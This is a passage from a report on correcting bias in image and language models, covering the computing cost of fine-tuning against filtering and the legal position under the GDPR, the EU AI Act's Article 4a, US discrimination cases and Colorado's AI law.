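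Smith and colleagues call the computing costs of deeper corrections prohibitive, which seems too strong. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, fine-tuning with the alignment loss would cost about $770. If generating a picture takes three seconds on the same processor and filtering requires 2.1 surplus pictures for each one returned, fine-tuning would use less computation than filtering after about 220,000 returned pictures. A large image service would pass that number quickly, but a small design studio might never reach it.

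Losses in quality are harder to compare. Smith and colleagues point out that there is no standard benchmark for corrections and the code for some important methods isn't available. They want future benchmarks to measure bias, image quality, faithfulness to the prompt, performance on new concepts and side effects together. Until then, researchers may report little loss in quality only because they didn't measure what got worse.

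### The stages compared

The gains below come from different models and measures, so they show what each stage can achieve but don't rank the stages.

| Stage | Typical gain | Known failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Small to moderate reductions in stereotypes; can restore a balance that filtering removed | Developers can't predict the finished model's bias from the data | Moderate: controlled experiments, mostly on small models or short training runs |
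| Fine-tuning image models | Gender bias reduced by half or more on prompts like those in training | Weaker on freely worded prompts; quality gaps can remain or grow | Good for Stable Diffusion 1.5, limited for newer models |
| Fine-tuning language models | Ranges from halved toxicity to merely slower growth of bias | Stereotypes return in indirect or realistic tasks; later training can undo the correction | Mixed: results depend on the model and test |
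| Instructions and rewritten prompts | Large in simple tests | Extra context can bring bias back; added diversity can be historically false | Good evidence that both the gains and the failures occur |
| Filtering finished outputs | Almost exact group proportions, as labelled | Classifier errors; no improvement in how the model depicts each group | Strong for proportions, with proofs and experiments |
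| Editing activations | Hiring gaps of up to about 12 percentage points reduced to below 2.5 | Can change how strict the model is; anyone with the weights can leave the edit out | Moderate: one detailed hiring study and partial support from other tasks |

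## Is it lawful to use race, sex or health data to correct a model?

Most corrections require knowing which group people belong to. Suppose a bank wants to check whether its lending model rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. EU privacy law generally forbids the bank from using its customers' ethnicity. If the bank finds a gap, discrimination law limits what it may do to correct it. Using group data to test a model is broadly lawful under certain conditions, but changing a person's result because of their group is usually unlawful. The law is unsettled on training methods, which fall between these two cases.

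### Which data are restricted?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to special-category data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may use these data only under a few exceptions. One is explicit consent, but it is of little use to an employer because an applicant who fears rejection can't freely refuse. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer that compares selection rates for men and women needs only an ordinary legal basis.

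In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data are sensitive if they reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation. A company that infers applicants' ethnic origin from their surnames, instead of asking them, is therefore probably under the same restriction.

Privacy law does not protect invented people. A counterfactual pair made from a fictional CV involves no personal data, and a classifier's guess about an AI-generated face normally involves none either. But measuring selection rates requires data about real applicants, so privacy law mainly obstructs the tests that detect indirect discrimination. It also covers the race-labelled photographs of real people that developers use to train attribute classifiers.

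The United States has no general ban of this kind, but Regulation B has long barred lenders from asking most applicants for non-mortgage loans about their race or sex. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, which adds the kind of classification error described in the last section.

### Article 4a, condition by condition

Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, is an exception that permits the use of special-category data to find and correct bias. It replaces a narrower provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Those providers may use such data only when strictly necessary to meet their duties under Article 10, and they must satisfy six conditions on top of the GDPR's ordinary rules.

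The company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. A developer who suspects that a CV screener penalises Muslim names can test it with invented CVs, so it cannot justify using real applicants' religion. If it instead suspects that postcodes or career histories put Muslims at a disadvantage, invented CVs will cover only the combinations the developer thought of, and real data may be necessary.

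Two conditions concern security. The company must place technical limits on re-using the data and protect it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). It must also control and document access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.

No other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this stops a bank from sending ethnicity records to the vendor that fine-tunes its model, or from uploading them to the fine-tuning service of a closed model. The vendor would have to run its software on the bank's own systems. It is unclear whether an outside auditor, or a cloud company that only stores the data on the bank's instructions, counts as another party.

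The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Later training can undo a correction, and a company that has deleted the data must then collect them again to repeat the test. It could argue that the correction isn't finished while it is still retraining the model, but that would make the deletion rule meaningless for companies that never stop retraining.

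Finally, the company's records must explain why it strictly needed special-category data and why other data would not have worked.

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The exception can therefore cover a company that fine-tunes a general model and sells or uses the result. A researcher who only publishes an adapter may be neither a provider nor a deployer, so might need a different exception.

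Under this second paragraph, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A lender could probably meet this test for a biased credit score. Someone who wants an image model to generate a better ethnic mix of engineers would have to show that skewed pictures harm fundamental rights, which is much harder.

The extension expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. A company whose system isn't high-risk can choose not to look, and many probably will, because looking brings paperwork and legal risk. According to the regulation's recitals, the exception should apply already, so that providers of high-risk systems can prepare for the duties that begin in December 2027.

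### What the data protection authorities objected to

The European Commission's draft of November 2025 was looser. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle, because bias left in a model may put more people at risk than the data used to find it, and no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they feared abuse and asked for changes.

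| What the authorities asked for | What the final text does |
|---|---|
| Replace "necessary" with the older, tougher standard of "strictly necessary" | Adopts it for all companies |
| Limit the extension to biases whose effects are serious enough | Limits the kinds of bias, but sets no level of seriousness |
| Give examples of systems that are not high-risk but justify the exception | Gives one: tools that assess applications for public permits or licences |
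| State clearly whether companies must look for bias or merely may | They may; the text rules out a duty |

The authorities got most of what they wanted, but the answer to their last point limits which legal basis some companies can use. The GDPR also requires an ordinary legal basis for any use of personal data, and a company with no duty to look for bias can't cite a legal obligation as that basis. It will probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which means weighing them against the interests of the people whose data it uses.

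Article 4a removes only the privacy obstacle. It gives nobody permission to treat people differently once the company knows their group.

### Is the correction itself discrimination?

American critics of group-conscious correction usually start with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had set promotion exams for its firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates, and everyone who scored high enough for the available posts was white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim.

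White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the exam sued and won, five votes to four. The Court held that discarding results because of race is disparate treatment, unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Black pass rate was 0.54 of the white rate, far below four-fifths, but this was not enough because the city lacked strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative.

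The Court added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. Scholars disagree about whether retraining a CV screener counts as designing a test or as throwing out results. In 2017 Joshua Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci* as a warning against revising an algorithm after seeing whom it selects, and recommended building in fairness from the start. Pauline Kim replied the same year that an employer may audit a model and change it for future applicants. Kim's reading seems better, because the firefighters had already studied for and passed their exam, while future applicants have no results to lose.

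Scholars also disagree about using race during training. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned in 2020 that courts might treat many fairness methods as affirmative action and strike them down. Jason Bent concluded that year that both the statutes and the Constitution could allow them. Kim argued in 2022 that many corrections aren't affirmative action, because they remove an unfair disadvantage instead of granting a preference.

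Two later Supreme Court decisions strengthen the warning. In 2023 the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In 2025 it held that white, male or heterosexual workers who sue under Title VII face the same standard of proof as anyone else.

Kim's distinction between removing a disadvantage and granting a preference is useful, but how it applies depends on the fairness target. If a model takes three points off for a woman's name, removing the penalty gives women no preference. Training a screener to select men and women at equal rates is harder to classify. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women were suitable, so equal selection rates favour women if the figures are accurate. Equal rates may only correct for past bias if that bias distorted the figures, but the company would have to prove this.

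Hiding people's group membership from the finished model doesn't fully answer the objection. In 2018 Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley imagined an employer that knows only applicants' work experience and hair length. Women have less experience and longer hair on average. A model trained towards equal selection rates for men and women, but not shown anyone's sex when it decides, learns to reward long hair. This helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women, so the method can be unfair to individuals in both groups while appearing neutral.

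### Positive action in Europe

EU law allows "positive action", meaning measures to compensate for a group's disadvantages. The Court of Justice set the limits mainly in cases about women in public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man in fields where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because the employer had to assess each candidate individually and could choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a woman over a better-qualified man.

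A lower pass mark for women resembles the rule in *Kalanke*, because software applies it automatically. If it admits women who are less qualified than the men it excludes, *Abrahamsson* is also a problem. A human reviewer who could really change the outcome would bring the system closer to *Marschall*.

The Court has been more tolerant at earlier stages. In *Badeck* (2000) it accepted rules in the German state of Hesse that reserved training places for women and guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. A CV screener that chooses people for interview is closer to the situation in *Badeck* than one that makes the final appointment.

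All these judgments assume that someone receives a preference. A developer who only removes a penalty can argue that the correction is ordinary equal treatment and needs no special permission. That argument is strongest when counterfactual pairs show the penalty and weaker when the only evidence is a difference in selection rates.

### Colorado's law and the federal challenge

A Colorado law led to a lawsuit over this argument. In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on AI systems. The law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and education. Its definition of discrimination excluded uses of a system to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

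The state postponed the law's start date to 30 June 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). On 9 April xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block it. xAI argues that building a model is an expressive act protected by the First Amendment, and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state's views (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, 2026). The argument treats a fairness correction as compelled speech. The company also brought claims based on equal protection, due process and interstate commerce.

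The federal government joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had joined a suit against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) objects to both the diversity exemption and the duty itself, which it says makes companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), it argues that every system will show some disparities and that deployers who fear liability will adjust their systems to remove them, so "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

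The diversity exemption was easier to challenge because it openly allowed different treatment for the sake of diversity. I think the broader claim, as stated, goes too far. The law required reasonable care rather than equal results, and a company can often reduce a disparity without classifying any applicant, for instance by dropping a language requirement the job doesn't need.

If a duty to prevent unintentional disparities were unconstitutional for this reason, Title VII's disparate-impact rules could be struck down too. Justice Scalia predicted this conflict between Title VII and the Constitution in *Ricci*, but the majority avoided it by deciding the case under the statute alone.

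The parties agreed to pause the case, and on 27 April the court barred Colorado from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. According to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026), the new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the risk-management programme. From 1 January 2027, companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision, explain unfavourable outcomes within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

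The new law still matters to fine-tuners. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a company becomes a "developer" if it deliberately modifies a system so that its intended use now includes such decisions. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law also still applies. When someone sues under it over one of these decisions, the court divides liability between developer and deployer by fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract.

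### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A company can avoid much of the dispute by training several models and choosing the fairest of those that work equally well. This is a search for a less discriminatory alternative. It is possible because models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Here are two screeners for the 200 applicants in the earlier example:

| | Model A | Model B |
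|---|---|---|
| Men selected, of 100 | 58 | 44 |
| Women selected, of 100 | 26 | 40 |
| Women's selection rate divided by men's | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Suitable people among the 84 selected | 62 | 62 |
| Wrong decisions, of 200 | 40 | 40 |

Both models are right 80% of the time and give the employer the same number of suitable people, but only Model B meets the four-fifths guideline. A developer can find alternatives like Model B by changing the random seed, the weights on the training examples or the strength of a fairness penalty. Emily Black, Pauline Kim, Solon Barocas and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should have a legal duty to search for these alternatives before using a model in areas such as hiring, lending and housing.

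Many lawyers regard this as the safer route. The company chooses the model before anyone applies, so no applicant loses a result they already had, and the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. The search also prepares an American employer for the last stage of a Title VII case, which concerns less discriminatory alternatives. In the EU, an employer can hardly call a model necessary if it had an equally good one that excluded fewer women. The search also suits Article 4a, since the company needs group data only to compare the models and can then delete the data.

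Critics can answer that a company that rejects Model A because of whom it selects is doing what New Haven did. The closest ruling on this point involves a selective public high school in Virginia that adopted admission rules that ignored race. Opponents said that officials had chosen the rules to change the school's racial mix, but a federal appeals court upheld them in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. This is encouraging for companies, but that refusal sets no precedent, and two justices dissented from it.

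The example also shows that "less discriminatory" depends on the measure. Model A wrongly rejects 12% of suitable men and 40% of suitable women, while Model B wrongly rejects 26% of suitable men and 17% of suitable women. A suitable man rejected by Model B could complain that the company merely moved the errors to his group. A model that also balanced these error rates would be easier to defend.

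Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas point out that a company can almost always find a less discriminatory model in hindsight, on applicants whose outcomes are already known, but the advantage may not carry over to new applicants. The company should therefore confirm its choice on data that it did not use in the search. The researchers also prove that finding the best alternative is computationally hard in general, so a better model may exist even if a search fails to find one.

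### Legal exposure by stage

The risk depends mostly on when the company uses group data and whether it uses them to make decisions about a particular person. The table's ratings for decisions such as hiring and lending are judgements based on the law above.

| Use of group data | Examples | Risk of a discrimination claim | EU privacy position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Counterfactual pairs, selection rates | Low | Invented CVs are free of restrictions; real special-category data need an exception such as Article 4a |
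| Choosing between models | Search for a less discriminatory alternative | Fairly low | As for testing |
| Training | Reweighting, swapped names, fairness penalties | Disputed; lower for removing a penalty than for enforcing equal rates | Article 4a may apply, with deletion afterwards |
| Running the model, with the same change for everyone | Editing activations to neutralise race and sex | Fairly low | Invented cases may be enough |
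| Deciding about one person | Separate pass marks, fairness shields | High | Article 4a fits badly, because the company needs every new applicant's group |

The law is clearest on separate pass marks. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lowering the pass mark for women, as in the earlier example, appears to break this rule. A shield that overturns a decision because of the applicant's group has much the same problem.

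Activation editing happens while the model is making decisions, but it doesn't require knowing the applicant's group and is applied to everyone in the same way. Legally, it resembles deleting names from CVs. The employer should still check that the edit hasn't put anyone at a new disadvantage.

British privacy law similarly allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but that exception does not cover decisions about a particular person. The Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group over an equally qualified candidate from outside it, provided that the employer has no policy of doing so routinely. Software that applied the preference every time would closely resemble such a policy.

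Image models carry less risk at every stage, and their developers mainly need to watch the privacy rules on labelled photographs of real people.

### What no court has decided

No American court appears to have ruled on whether training with race or sex labels is disparate treatment when the finished model never receives an applicant's race or sex. It is also unsettled whether a language model's score for a CV is an "employment-related test" under the 1991 ban. If it isn't, the most explicit prohibition on separate pass marks would not apply, though the general ban on disparate treatment still would. Courts haven't said how much accuracy an employer must give up for a fairer model, so it is unclear whether an alternative that is 80% accurate instead of 81% would count as equally useful.

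The EU Court of Justice has not decided whether removing bias from a model is positive action or simply equal treatment. It has not interpreted Article 4a either, so companies don't know how thoroughly they must try synthetic data before using group data, or whether deleting the group data is enough when a model trained on it remains in use.

The constitutional challenge to Colorado's law is also unresolved. As of mid-November 2026, the docket showed no injunction request from xAI and no ruling on its claims. xAI's deadline is 28 days after the state adopts final rules, and the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) was taking comments on a draft until 26 October. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the replacement law removed many of the disputed provisions, which may make some or all of the claims moot. If so, a court would have to decide in another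 case whether a state can require companies to prevent unintentional bias.
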